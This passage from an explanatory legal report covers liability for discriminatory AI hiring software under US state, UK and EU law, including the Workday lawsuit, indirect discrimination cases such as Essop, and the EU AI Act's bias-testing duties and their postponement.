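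In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That claim falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, where a defendant only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. The suit includes claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd", because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state instead.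 These rulings let the case continue but do not decide whether the software discriminates.

### Colorado and other states

States can also ban discriminatory effects. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before those duties began, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as moving the focus from the technology to its results.

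The details were still in dispute in the autumn. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks that businesses get at least 12 months to prepare after the rules are final, objecting that they currently have too little time. The attorney general's office has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Businesses will also have to provide meaningful human review, although human staff at DUO made the disparity worse. The start date may also matter little in practice, because enforcement was suspended as of October, after xAI sued over the earlier law, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

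An Illinois law on AI in employment took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker. It forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for them. The postcode program would likely violate this law whatever its designers intended. States including Illinois, California and Massachusetts also require some employers to report on their workforce, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements*. State laws against discriminatory effects may face a federal challenge. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* explains that the 2025 order directs the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact.

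### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

In Britain and the EU, claimants don't have to prove that anyone wanted to discriminate, even for direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Peter James had to pay at 61 while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly, because James would have got in free if he had been a woman.

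The pension age depended entirely on sex, whereas some people from group A live in the employer's postcode. But using a looser proxy can sometimes be direct discrimination too. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company put meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, and less than two metres up elsewhere, saying that this prevented tampering. The EU's Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though the shopkeeper who complained was not Roma. The applicant could argue that the postcode's weight comes entirely from the managers' prejudice, since the weight falls to zero once the program takes ethnicity into account. But a court might answer that the employer's reason for using the postcode was not related to ethnic origin.

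Indirect discrimination is easier to prove than direct discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives and section 19 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, the claimant has to show that a neutral rule puts her and her group at a particular disadvantage, but not why it does. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a test required for promotion at about 40% of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew the reason. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't need to establish the reason, which should help people rejected by a program too complex for anyone to interpret.

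The employer then has to prove that the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, which means that it is suitable for that aim and goes no further than necessary. Hiring good staff is a legitimate aim, but copying prejudiced managers is not a suitable way to achieve it, so the postcode program should fail this test. Even if the program did predict good work, it could still fail if there were a less discriminatory alternative. In the United States the applicant has to prove that one exists, while in Europe the employer has to show that it needed this program. A European court can also weigh the employer's benefit against the harm to the group.

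The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied this approach to a learned algorithm in February 2025. It found that Facebook's system for showing job adverts indirectly discriminated by sex, although the Institute's findings are not binding. Intent can still affect the remedy. In Britain, if an employer did not intend to discriminate indirectly, an employment tribunal must consider other remedies before awarding damages.

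European law also restricts corrections that favour a group. In *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. A British employer can use ethnicity to break a tie between equally qualified candidates, but cannot have a general policy of preferring one group. Dropping the postcode is much safer, because it removes an unjustified rule without giving anyone a preference.

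### The EU's AI Act

Equality law is mostly enforced after someone complains, but the EU's AI Act requires checks beforehand for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers, regardless of their intent, to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, then take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

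A developer often can't check for ethnic bias without knowing people's ethnicity, and European data protection law tightly restricts the use of that information. The Act as adopted in 2024 therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to use it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also keep the information secure and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

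Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Britain has no equivalent act. An applicant in either place can already sue for indirect discrimination, but the Act will not oblige developers of hiring systems to look for bias themselves until December 2027.
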